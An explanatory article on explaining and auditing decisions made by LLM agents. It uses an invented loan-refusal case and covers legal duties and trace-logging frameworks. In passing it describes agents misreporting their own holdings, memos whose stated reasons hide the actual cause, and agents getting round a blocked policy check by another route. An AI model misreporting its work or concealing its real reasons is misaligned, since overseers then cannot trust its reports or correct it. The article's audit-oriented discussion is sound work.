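# Explaining the outputs of language models and AI agents: source tracing, independent review and bias detection

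## The four questions and the kind of system they are asked about

A language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on text. It produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Organizations use these models to read applications, look up records and recommend decisions about people. Explaining one of those decisions means saying why the system produced it, in a way that someone else can check against evidence. The field that studies this is called explainable AI, and most of its methods were developed for models that took one input and returned one score.

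People who rely on a decision made with a language model mostly want to know four things:

- What drove the output?
- Can someone who did not make the decision check the reasoning?
- Can a reviewer trace each step back to source data?
- Did bias enter along the way?

People affected by a decision usually want an explanation they can act on. *What goes into an explanation?*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says they can use the reasons to challenge the decision if they think the reasoning is flawed, or to change their circumstances and try again if they think it is sound. The official or manager who signs off must decide whether to approve a recommendation they did not work out themselves. Auditors, who review the decision later, need evidence they can reproduce. Regulators need documentation and incident records, often for many decisions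 at once. In *Transparency in Agentic AI*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) argue that one stored record can serve all these audiences if each gets a suitable view of it. The information each audience is legally entitled to is a separate matter.

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from another list, the questions a financial firm asks about a trading system: what information it had, why it acted, what it did, and how far anyone can trust that account. Raza and colleagues list a user's questions: why did I get this result, how did the system reach it, and what does it mean for me? Neither list mentions bias, which needs its own question. A lender could answer all of Ren and colleagues' questions for every application and still not notice that it turns down one group more often than another, because that pattern may show only across many applications.

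### Agents, runs and traces

An agent is a language model that works in steps, calling tools, reading the results and choosing what to do next. A tool call is a request to other software, such as a search, a database query or a payment. In retrieval, a common case, software searches a store of documents and adds the passages it finds to the model's input, so the model can draw on them as well as on its training.

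A run is one execution of an agent, or of a group of agents, on one task, from request to outcome. The trace is the stored record of that run's messages, tool calls, results, approvals and errors. It may also include the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, which is the text the model produces while working toward its answer. The decision chain is the whole sequence of steps that together produce the decision, whether taken by models, ordinary software or people.

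### A loan refused on a misread income

In an invented example, a lender uses three agents to process a loan application. Agent A reads the applicant's income from bank statements. Agent B looks up the lender's policy and outside records. Agent C uses their results to write a memo recommending approval or refusal, and a loan officer signs it.

The applicant pays 1,100 a month on existing debts and earns 3,200 a month. The lender's policy caps debt payments at 40% of income. Agent A misreads the income as 2,300, which changes the calculation as follows:

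| | Monthly debt payments | Monthly income | Ratio | Outcome at a 40% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct figures | 1,100 | 3,200 | 34.4% | Within the limit |
| Agent A's reading | 1,100 | 2,300 | 47.8% | Refusal |

Debts of 1,100 require an income of at least 2,750 to stay within the limit (1,100 ÷ 0.40). Agent A's income figure could have been up to 450 too low without changing the outcome, but it was 900 too low.

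Agent C's memo contains an income of 2,300, debt payments of 1,100, a ratio of 47.8% and a limit of 40%, followed by a recommendation to refuse. The division is correct, the policy is the right one and the conclusion follows, so an officer who reads the memo for consistency will find nothing wrong. To find the error, somebody has to check the bank statements.

### Record, justification and faithful explanation

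People use the word "explanation" for at least three things that the loan case shows to be different.

A record states what happened, for example that agent A opened these statements at this time and returned 2,300, that agent B retrieved this version of the policy, and that the officer approved. In the interviews for *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), people who build multi-agent systems wanted audit logs of every action, and they wanted agents to explain how they reached a decision, including the data sources and processing steps. A log alone does not provide that explanation. A complete log of the loan run contains both the statements and the figure 2,300, but no entry marks the figure as false or as the reason for the refusal.

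Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, separate these matters by drawing a run as a graph. Its nodes are items, such as documents, tool results and claims, and the steps that used or produced them. Every link has a type, so "influenced" and "supports" remain different relations. They call the full graph execution provenance, where provenance means the record of where a piece of data came from and how it was changed along the way. Evidence tracing is a narrower view that keeps the links showing support, contradiction and where content came from. They point out that a tool result can influence a decision without justifying it, and that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action while supporting nothing. In the same way, the figure 2,300 caused the refusal even though the bank statements contradict it.

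A justification is a set of reasons that would support the decision. Philosophers similarly distinguish normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone in fact acts (*Reasons for Action*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016). In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) applies the distinction to credit scoring and argues that applicants need the justification. We expect a judge to give reasons based on law and fact, not to disclose the neuron firings behind a ruling. Similarly, a list of model weights would hardly help an applicant contest a refusal. A useful answer would set out the facts of the case, the relevant rules and an argument connecting them.

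This fairly describes what an applicant can use, but it gives little protection against a wrong cause. Górski concedes that language models can write "seemingly convincing" justifications and sometimes invent facts, and proposes supporting them with a layer of logical rules. Rules that check only the reasoning would have passed agent C's memo, because its logic is sound even though its income figure is wrong.

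An explanation can also justify a decision while misstating its cause. Suppose the applicant did earn 2,300, but agent C recommended refusal because of the applicant's address. A memo citing the 47.8% ratio would justify the refusal, but a reviewer looking for bias would find no trace of it there. Official guidance does not always separate justification from cause. The ICO describes the primary aim of explaining as "justifying a particular result" to the person affected, and the same guidance asks organizations to show how the system behaved to get to that result.

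A faithful explanation names what caused the output. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did with one particular input. Faithfulness matters most when someone uses the explanation as evidence. For instance, a developer trying to correct an error will fix the wrong thing if the explanation points to the wrong input. Creditors in the United States must give a refused applicant the principal reasons for the refusal, and Shanklin and colleagues interpret that duty as requiring faithful explanations.

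By this standard, the loan memo is partly right. If the ratio did drive agent C's recommendation, the memo faithfully explains that step. But it is incomplete as an explanation of the refusal, because it leaves out agent A's misreading, without which the ratio would not have been 47.8%.

Testing for faithfulness is less settled than the definition suggests, even for a single model. Two common tests both compute s(x) − s(x′), where s is the model's score for the output being explained, x is the full input and x′ is a reduced one. The sufficiency test keeps only the inputs that the explanation names, and a small drop in score favors the explanation. The comprehensiveness test removes those inputs, and a large drop favors it. For example, an applicant may be over the debt limit and have recently defaulted, when either fact alone leads to refusal. An explanation that names only the debt does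 well on sufficiency because the debt alone still leads to refusal, but badly on comprehensiveness because the default still leads to refusal once the debt is removed. Shanklin and colleagues show that the two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that anyone who picks a test has to justify the choice by what the explanation is for.

### Debevoise's five kinds of explainability

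Explanations also differ in what they explain. *AI Explainability Explained*, a July 2025 article by the law firm Debevoise, distinguishes five kinds of explainability. The table applies them to the loan.

| Kind | What it covers | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Process | The steps taken, and the roles of AI and of people in them | Agents A, B and C did their parts and an officer signed |
| Design | The purpose, training, features and functions of the models | Which models the lender chose for each agent, and what they can do |
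| Data | The data used to train and operate the model, its origin and its suitability | The bank statements, policy text and outside records, plus the models' training data |
| Model | The inner mechanisms that produced the output | What inside agent A's network turned the statements into 2,300 |
| Rationale | The main drivers of the decision | A ratio above the limit, resting on a misread income |

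Debevoise gives the example of a mortgage refusal letter that cites a low credit score, a high debt-to-income ratio and insufficient collateral. The letter provides a rationale, which is all the firm believes US credit law requires. Model explainability would mean a full account of how every factor combined, which Debevoise considers unnecessary here and often impossible. Human decision-makers can't give such an account either, since a loan officer may not know how much her general view of the economy affected her decision. The firm concludes that most decisions made with generative AI can already be explained as well as we expect people to explain theirs.

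The comparison works better for model explainability than for rationale. Debevoise also says that a language model, when asked why it gave a particular answer, will almost certainly reply inaccurately, so the main drivers of the answer have to be identified some other way. Yet in its example of an AI tool that scores résumés, the firm assumes that the tool can identify the two factors that weighed most, when whether anyone can establish those factors is in dispute.

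None of the five kinds is specifically about bias. The ICO's list of six explanation types (rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, impact) covers bias under fairness, and its responsibility explanations include whom to contact for a human review. Authors also define terms differently. Debevoise uses "interpretability" for how understandable an output is to its intended user, while Raza and colleagues use it for how well a person can understand a model's internal mechanisms.

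### Why agents are harder to explain than a scoring formula

Suppose the lender had instead used a formula that refuses any application where debt payments exceed 40% of income. Anyone with the application and the formula could repeat the calculation and get the same answer. A wrong income figure would still produce a wrong refusal, but a reviewer could see the figure and how it led directly to the outcome. A language model's output can't be traced this way. As Debevoise notes, the outputs are probabilistic, and the same input will often give a somewhat different answer.

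*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) formally describes a further difficulty with agents. A conventional predictor computes y = f(x), and an explanation relates the output y to the input x. An agent's run is a trajectory, τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …), where s is the agent's internal state at each step, a is the action it takes, including any tool call, and o is the observation that comes back. Success or failure is a property of the whole sequence. The question is now why the agent took a particular action at a particular point, given everything it had seen so far, and scores for the features of a single input do not answer it.

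Because each observation shapes the next state, errors carry into later steps. Chaduvula and colleagues describe slow failures, in which small inconsistencies accumulate until a late step becomes irrecoverable, and fast failures, in which one wrong choice makes the run fail. The loan resembles a fast failure because a single misreading decides it, but here the failure isn't visible. Agent C receives 2,300 as a settled figure, and the run finishes normally.

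Ren and colleagues trace a similar error through a fictional example in which an agent trades NVIDIA shares. On Day 1 the agent reads an altered headline and stores in its memory that the company's outlook is positive. It then relies on that entry to order 2,000 shares on Day 3 and another 1,000 on Day 5. The firm investigates after a loss on Day 9. The reviewer must find the altered headline, which the genuine news feed never carried, and then every order that depended on it. The agent's own account is poor evidence for this, since it reports a holding of 3,000 shares while the broker's statement shows 2,800.

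Ren and colleagues explain that earlier oversight of algorithms and models could rely on three things. Someone had written down the logic behind a decision. The system's state was the firm's own book, which the firm reconciled every day. An approved version, given the same inputs, did the same thing until a controlled change replaced it. None of these holds for agents built on language models. They give a free-text rationale that may misstate why they acted, they carry memory from one session to the next, and they may not make the same decision again given the same inputs. A vendor can also update a hosted model, leaving the firm running a version it has not validated.

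The evidence may also be spread across several organizations. In the loan case, the lender holds the statements and the officer's approval, the developer of the language model may be the only one with details of the version that ran, and a credit agency may hold the records that agent B consulted. In a January 2026 report on agentic AI, the ICO listed the difficulty of settling who is responsible for what along this supply chain as a new data protection risk, but held that organizations remain responsible for the agents they develop or deploy. A summary of that report on Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, adds that agents increasingly communicate with one another in ways people cannot directly observe, and that it may be hard to find and correct someone's data across connected components. An applicant who proves an income of 3,200 needs the lender to correct agent A's output and everything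 based on it in agent C's work and the loan file.

Responsibility divides in a similar way. Raza and colleagues recommend attributing results at the level of the team, the individual agent and the tool. Under that scheme, the chain as a whole is responsible for the refusal, and agent A, or any tool it called to read the statements, is responsible for the misreading.

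## Who is owed an explanation and what the rules require

The duties to explain decisions made with AI are spread across data protection, consumer credit, product safety, medical device and banking rules, many of which predate AI agents. They also protect different people. A refused applicant can demand reasons, a loan officer or doctor needs enough material to check a recommendation, and a supervisor can ask for records that the others don't see.

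### European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, puts its duties on the controller, the organization that decides why and how to use personal data, which in the loan case is the lender. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. If a contract or consent makes such a decision lawful, the person affected can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

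The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. The dispute began when a mobile operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. It also sent her a score that indicated very good credit standing, the opposite of the result the operator had acted on.

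An expert appointed by the Viennese court proposed requiring the company to disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value it assigned her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. The company would also have to list the scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify the information.

The CJEU set a different test, under which the woman was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that test. The controller must give an explanation even when the processing is complex. The court added that, for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

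A lender could meet that standard in the loan case with two sentences: "We recorded your income as 2,300 a month. With an income of 2,750 or more, your debts would have been within our limit." The applicant knows that she earns 3,200, so she would see the error at once. This explanation is easy to write because the lender's policy is a fixed threshold. If agent C had weighed a dozen circumstances, the lender would first have to test how a different income would have affected the decision.

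The words "actually applied" also require a faithful explanation, so a plausible justification written afterwards would not be enough. If Dun & Bradstreet's real profiling differed from the result it had reported to the woman, the company had to explain the difference.

People have a separate right to check their data. The CJEU based it on the opening words of Article 15(1), which give people access to their personal data so that they can make sure it is correct. That access extends to a credit profile that the controller generated itself. By the same reasoning, the applicant could obtain the figure of 2,300 and then have the lender correct it, even though it came from agent A and appears nowhere in her bank statements.

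Trade secrets don't automatically override either right. A controller that believes an answer would reveal a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases. A lender therefore needs evidence it can give to an authority, even if a supplier's contract forbids showing it to customers.

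### When a loan officer signs the decision

An officer signs agent C's memo, so the lender could argue that the refusal does not rest solely on automated processing. The CJEU weakened that argument in its 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit agency. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a note by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to contract with someone.

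SCHUFA was about a score that one company passed to another. In the loan case, software passes a recommendation to an employee of the same lender, and it is less certain that the same reasoning applies. If officers approve nearly every memo without opening the statements, a court could plausibly treat the memo as the decision. If they reread the statements and sometimes depart from the recommendation, Article 22 probably doesn't apply. To argue either way, the lender needs records of what officers opened before signing and how often they disagreed.

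*Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry, describes a gap in Article 22 of the GDPR. Lawyers had long accepted that human involvement makes a difference only if the person has the training and authority to depart from the machine's proposal. But on a widespread view, Article 22 no longer applied once the process ensured that a person examined each case, even if that person tended to defer to the machine.

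A newer rule makes the argument less important for consumer loans. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, whose national rules were due to apply from 20 November 2026, covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person studies the file and makes the final decision. The consumer has the right to ask the creditor for a review and for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing.

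### The AI Act's duties on providers and deployers

The EU's 2024 AI Act regulates AI systems much as other laws regulate products. It divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Providers outside the EU fall under the Act if they place systems on the EU market (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A lender that builds its three agents on a purchased language model and puts them into service under its own name is probably both provider and deployer.

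Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, which include assessing people's creditworthiness. Four articles deal with the evidence and oversight that an explanation of such a system would depend on:

- **Article 12, logging.** The system must be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime.
- **Article 13, instructions for use.** The provider must give deployers what they need to interpret the output, including how to collect and read the logs. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe any features that help explain the output.
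- **Article 14, human oversight.** The provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, resist the tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it.
- **Article 26, deployers.** The deployer must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority for it, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. It must also tell people that it is using a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

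These four articles give the applicant only that last notice. Their other requirements benefit the officer, the lender and the authorities. Article 12 does not list the intermediate results that an agent's log must contain, so a lender could record every start time and error code but not the figure of 2,300.

The Act has no exemption for agents. The 2026 amendments name agentic AI in a list of codes for the bodies that assess whether systems conform to the Act. It is harder to tell where one system ends and the next begins. Article 6(3) removes some tasks from the high-risk category, such as preparatory work that does not materially influence a decision, and a vendor selling agent A as a document reader might claim that exemption. Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that a system excluded at the provider's level also falls outside the right to an explanation. But they also argue that a deployer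 can't avoid giving an explanation by saying it used a high-risk system only for minor tasks. The lender would still owe an explanation for the chain, which exists to assess creditworthiness.

### Whether the right to an explanation moved to 2027

Article 86 of the AI Act gives an affected person the right to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of a system listed in Annex III (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*, the European Commission's current version of the text). The explanations must cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

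The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the Act's timetable. Its adoption can be dated to 16 June 2026, when the European Parliament (2026) adopted its position, or to 8 July, the date the Official Journal gives for the regulation. It was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

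The amended Article 113 postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, except for one paragraph on guidelines. These sections contain Articles 12, 13, 14 and 26, and now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. The amendment does not postpone Chapter IX, Section 4, which contains Article 86. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general start date remained August 2026, so Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026.

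It is doubtful that anyone can use the Article 86 right to an explanation yet. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes an Annex III system high-risk, Article 6(2), is in one of the postponed sections. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already includes creditworthiness assessment. The lender could also cite the amended Article 111(2), under which the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in service before the new date only if the design of those systems later changes significantly. The prohibitions in Article 5 apply regardless, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

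On balance, the lender has the stronger textual case for now. Article 111(2) could also protect an existing loan system after December 2027, but it is unclear how much an agent's model, tools or instructions can change before its design counts as significantly changed. These arguments would help the lender little, because the GDPR and the credit directive already require much the same explanation.

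Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organization, concludes that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR's right to an explanation does. It would then mainly cover decisions in which a person took a real part. Wendehorst and Dorffner interpret Article 86 as covering, in principle, any use of a system's output that could materially influence the outcome.

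### Refused credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles an applicant who is refused credit to a statement of specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the act, generally gives the creditor 30 days from a completed application to send the reasons or a notice of the right to request them. The creditor must state the principal reasons, and it is not enough to say that the applicant did not meet internal standards or that her score was too low.

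The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the creditor actually considered. This is close to the CJEU's "actually applied", but US law requires less detail, since the creditor need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender could accurately write "excessive obligations in relation to income", a phrase from Regulation B's sample form, because the ratio did lead to the refusal. But the applicant would not learn that the lender had put her income at 2,300 unless she suspected a mistake and asked.

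The duty applies whatever technology a creditor uses, including agents. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said so in two circulars. In 2022 it wrote that a creditor may not use an algorithm so complex that the creditor cannot give specific reasons. In 2023 it added that a creditor may not pick the nearest reason from the sample form if that reason is inaccurate or too vague. The bureau withdrew a large body of guidance in May 2025, so anyone citing either circular should check its status first. The duty comes from the statute and Regulation B, so it does not depend on the circulars.

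Evidence for the reasons would include the application, the figures used, the policy version and something showing that the ratio led to the recommendation. Regulation B generally requires creditors to keep application records for 25 months after notifying the applicant. A lender that deleted its agents' logs after six months, the AI Act's minimum, could have to defend a refusal with a letter but no record of where the income figure came from.

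State law may require more. Colorado's 2024 AI act would have entitled people to the principal reasons for an adverse decision, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal with human review where feasible. In 2025 the legislature postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026 to allow time for revision. Lenders should therefore use the text currently in force rather than summaries of the 2024 act.

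### Clinical software that a doctor can check

Under US law, software that supports clinical decisions falls outside the definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that the clinician who receives a recommendation can independently review the basis for it, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when diagnosing or treating a patient. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets this criterion in guidance it reissued in January 2026.

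This is a condition for an exemption, so a developer whose product doesn't meet it hasn't broken a rule, but the product may then be a medical device that the FDA regulates. The patient gains no right to an explanation either way.

The criterion concerns what the clinician can review, so it covers agents as well as simple calculators. An agent might read a patient's notes, search the medical literature and recommend a drug. To review that recommendation, the clinician would need at least the patient data the agent used, the sources it relied on and the reasoning that connects them. If the agent had misread a kidney test, a summary that paired the wrong value with a correct guideline would look as sound as agent C's memo. A link to the laboratory report would let the clinician find the error, though a busy reviewer might still miss it.

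### Bank supervisors

Supervisors want evidence that a bank controls its models, whether or not a customer complains. In April 2026 the three main federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2. It describes "effective challenge", a critical analysis by people who know the subject, are independent enough to be objective, and have the standing to get changes made. If a vendor withholds a model's code or data, the agencies still expect the bank that bought it to understand the model's design, development data and performance.

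But a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rules. In the loan case, it would therefore not cover any of the three agents or the calculation that compares 47.8% with 40%. It would cover a conventional statistical credit score.

Even within its scope, the guidance is not enforceable and is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors can still act against legal violations or unsafe practices that result from poor control of models. A bank must choose suitable controls for the excluded tools under its own risk management practices.

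The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's version of *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies would issue a request for information on generative and agentic AI "in the near future". The request was still only planned in June, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, and it is unclear whether the agencies have published it since.

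Other supervisory material has begun to fill the gap. The OCC (2026) has issued a framework for examiners on banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence", including agents and credit decisions. The framework covers documentation and auditability, human control, vendor risk and independent challenge. In September, Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, had published questions, document requests and risk tiers for AI examinations. A bank using agents should therefore expect examiners to ask about them, despite the footnote in SR 26-2.

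Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that federal agencies spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, while state attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach.

Canada has taken a broader approach in Guideline E-23, issued by the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions. The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027, and its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning methods. It applies to all federally regulated financial institutions, with expectations that increase with the risk. A Canadian bank running the three loan agents would need to list them in its model inventory, document them and arrange review by people independent of their development. As in the United States, the bank owes these duties to its supervisor, and they give the applicant no right to an explanation.

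### How much explanation is enough

People can disagree about how much these rules require an organization to explain. Debevoise would hold AI to the same standard as people, and believes most decisions made with generative AI can already meet it.

This is largely right for the letter to the applicant. If the officer had misread the statements herself, she would have refused the loan for the same reason and written the same letter, and US credit law would not require a more detailed explanation. The lender can give the same explanation using agent C's memo, without knowing how the model works internally.

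The comparison is less helpful when someone disputes the reason. A court does not have to accept the officer's account and can question her, read her notes and compare how she treated similar applicants. In the earlier variation, where agent C recommended refusal because of the applicant's address, the memo would still cite the debt ratio. An investigator can question agent C too, but its answers are more model output, not witness testimony. Holding software to the human standard therefore has to include an equivalent investigation, for which the lender needs evidence beyond the memo.

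Jankov and Piernot wrote in November 2026 for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the organization with the legal duty often lacks the evidence. The lender in the basic loan case can avoid this problem because it has the statements, agent A's output, the policy and the memo. If it kept them all, one employee could compare the statements with the figure of 2,300 and find the mistake in minutes.

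Their objection is stronger if a vendor runs the whole chain and returns only the memo, because the lender owes the applicant an explanation but can't see where the income figure came from. It also applies in the address case, because testing whether the address mattered requires the same model version, which the vendor may have retired. The lender can reduce this risk only by agreeing contracts in advance that give it intermediate results, version details and access for testing.

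The AI Act will eventually support such contracts. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. In 2026, the European Union made breaches of this duty subject to fines. But Article 25 is also in a postponed section and will not apply to Annex III systems until December 2027.

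BEUC would set the standard higher than Debevoise does. It wants an explanation to include the system's purpose, the specific data used and how the outcome came about, with enough detail for a consumer to recognize a breach of the AI Act, such as missing human oversight. That goes beyond the wording of Article 86, and an applicant could hardly judge a lender's oversight from a letter. The request for the specific data is easier to defend. Including the income figure would take the lender almost no effort, and in the loan case it is the detail that lets the applicant discover the error.

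The table sets out the evidence each duty calls for, using the loan case wherever the duty could apply to it.

| Duty | Who owes it to whom | Evidence needed | Position for agents in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Articles 15 and 22 | Controller to the person affected | The income figure used, the rule applied, and what income would have changed the result | Applies if the decision is solely automated, which can include a recommendation that officers merely approve; access to personal data applies regardless |
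| Consumer Credit Directive | Creditor to consumer | The same, plus a record of any review requested | Applies through national law, even if an officer decides |
| AI Act Article 86 | Deployer to the person affected | What each agent contributed and the main elements of the refusal | Formally applies, but its practical effect before December 2027 is disputed |
| AI Act Articles 12, 13, 14 and 26 | Provider to deployer and authorities; deployer to authorities and, for notice, to the person affected | Logs, instructions for use, and proof that a competent person could override the system | Apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 |
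| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Creditor to applicant | Proof that the stated reasons were the ones that drove the refusal | Applies whatever technology is used |
| FDA's fourth criterion | Developer, as a condition of exemption from device regulation | Patient data, clinical sources and reasoning that a clinician can review | Can cover agents that advise clinicians |
| SR 26-2 | Bank, as non-binding guidance from its supervisor | Validation, monitoring and effective challenge by independent experts | Excludes agents, though other examination material covers them |
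| Guideline E-23 | Canadian financial institution to its supervisor | Model inventory, documentation and independent review | Takes effect on 1 May 2027 and includes AI models |

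## Recording a run so that it can be examined later

Much of the evidence these duties require exists only if the lender arranges to keep it before the run starts. A year after the refusal, the lender can still ask agent C for its reasons, but it can't recover the text agent A extracted from the bank statements, or a query that failed and was rerun, unless software stored them during the run.

### What to store at each step

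A good trace of the loan run lets a reviewer who has never seen the system follow the income figure from the bank statements to the officer's signature.

| Field | What to store | Why a reviewer of the loan needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The exact version, plus settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is | To know which model misread the statements, and to run it again |
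| Instructions | The full text each agent received, with its version | To see whether the lender told agent A to leave out irregular income |
| Retrieved documents | A copy of each document, its version and the passages that reached the model | To confirm that agent B used the policy in force that day |
| Tool calls | The arguments and the full result | To compare the text extracted from the statements with 2,300 |
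| Retries | Each failed attempt, the error and the agent's next step | To see whether agent A switched to a poorer scan after the first file failed to open |
| Blocked attempts | The action, the rule that stopped it and the agent's next step | To see whether an agent got round the rule by another route |
| Approvals | Who approved, when, what they opened and what they changed | To judge whether the officer looked at the statements |
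| Handoffs | What one agent passed to another, and for which task | To see that agent C received 2,300 as a bare number |
| Times | When each step ran, and the date to which each piece of data applies | To tell a current record from an outdated one |

If an agent keeps a memory between runs, its trace also needs to record when each memory was stored and which later decisions read it. In the trading example from Ren and colleagues, a reviewer needs this record to find every order that relied on the false belief the agent stored from the altered headline.

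Ren and colleagues also rank ten kinds of evidence by how often studies of trading agents record them. The agent's own reasoning and stated confidence come first, although the survey treats them as claims to test. Records from outside the agent, such as broker statements, are near the bottom, and reruns on identical inputs are last. None of the studies recorded everything a reviewer would need to reconstruct a single decision.

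A complete trace may still show that the decision was bad. Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou (2026), in *Auditable LLM Autonomy for Operational Decision-Making*, call a trace complete if it contains the linked items needed to reconstruct the decision later. They call it sufficient if those items show that the evidence supported the decision when the system made it. The loan trace could be complete but not sufficient, because it would show that the refusal lacked support. Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou also want systems to record what happened after each decision, including how often people overrode the system's decisions. If loan officers kept reversing refusals because of wrong incomes, that record would point the lender to agent A.

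### From a trace to a verdict

An auditor has to turn the trace into a finding. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, write the finding as a verdict with five parts:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action under audit, c is the context in which it happened, and ν is either "comply" or "violate", judged against a stated policy. The symbol r is the component or chain of components responsible, and σ is whatever protects the record from alteration.

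Suppose the lender has a rule that a second source must confirm an income before agent C uses it. A verdict on the loan might be that agent C used an income of 2,300 (s), which agent A had passed on without a retry or warning (c), and that this broke the rule (ν). The chain of responsibility would go from agent C back through agent A to the lending department that started the run (r), and a signed log would protect the evidence (σ).

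Each part depends on a different property of the system, which gives the framework its five dimensions.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | Main metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of the necessary fields kept for each |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of phases in the record; amount of activity missing |
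| Policy checkability | Can anyone decide whether the run complied? | Share of policies the record can decide; delay before a violation can be determined |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a full chain of responsibility; average length of the chain recovered |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Strength of protection, from 0 to 3; time needed to verify it |

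For actions, coverage measures the share of relevant actions that the log records, and fidelity measures how much of the information needed to reconstruct them it keeps. If the loan run has five relevant actions and the log has an entry for each, coverage is 5/5, or 1. If reconstructing an action requires four fields (tool, time, arguments and result) and the log keeps only the tool and the time, fidelity is 2/4, or 0.5. The auditor would learn that agent A opened the statements at 10:02, but not what it found there.

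Lifecycle coverage concerns whether a log records phases such as retries and approvals. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is stopped by a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval for the second version. If the log contained only the final email, an auditor couldn't tell whether the agent had followed the rules from the start or found a way around them. The share of phases recorded can mislead because it doesn't reflect their length. Missing one phase in ten gives 0.9 whether that phase lasted one step or a thousand, so the second metric measures the size of the gap. Even so, an unrecorded phase can look like one that never happened, unless the software marks where each phase begins and ends.

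Nian and colleagues count a run as auditable if it meets minimum scores on seven of the metrics, including all those for actions and phases, but they don't say where to set the minimums. Calculating how many actions a log missed also requires knowing which actions took place, so the lender would have to use test runs or compare its log with records from other systems.

### Why one missing field can make a rule undecidable

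The framework deals with structural policies, meaning rules that software can check against the fields in a log. Such a check has three possible results: comply, violate, or undecidable. Nian and colleagues prove that the result is undecidable if even one field that the policy requires is missing from every step that could help decide it.

The proof is short. A policy is decidable only if the fields recovered from all those steps together include all of F, which is impossible if any field in F is missing from every step. The paper states that this "is not a deep result", and it does follow almost directly from the definition. It is useful in practice because it shows that logging more events can't make up for a badly designed log format.

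The lender's rule on confirming income requires the income figure, its source, and the identity and figure of a second source. If the log format has no field for the second source, an auditor can't tell whether agent B checked a payroll record or nobody checked anything, however many entries the lender stores. With the field added, an entry of "second source: none" shows a violation. So does a payroll figure of 3,200 next to agent A's 2,300, because the second source contradicts the first.

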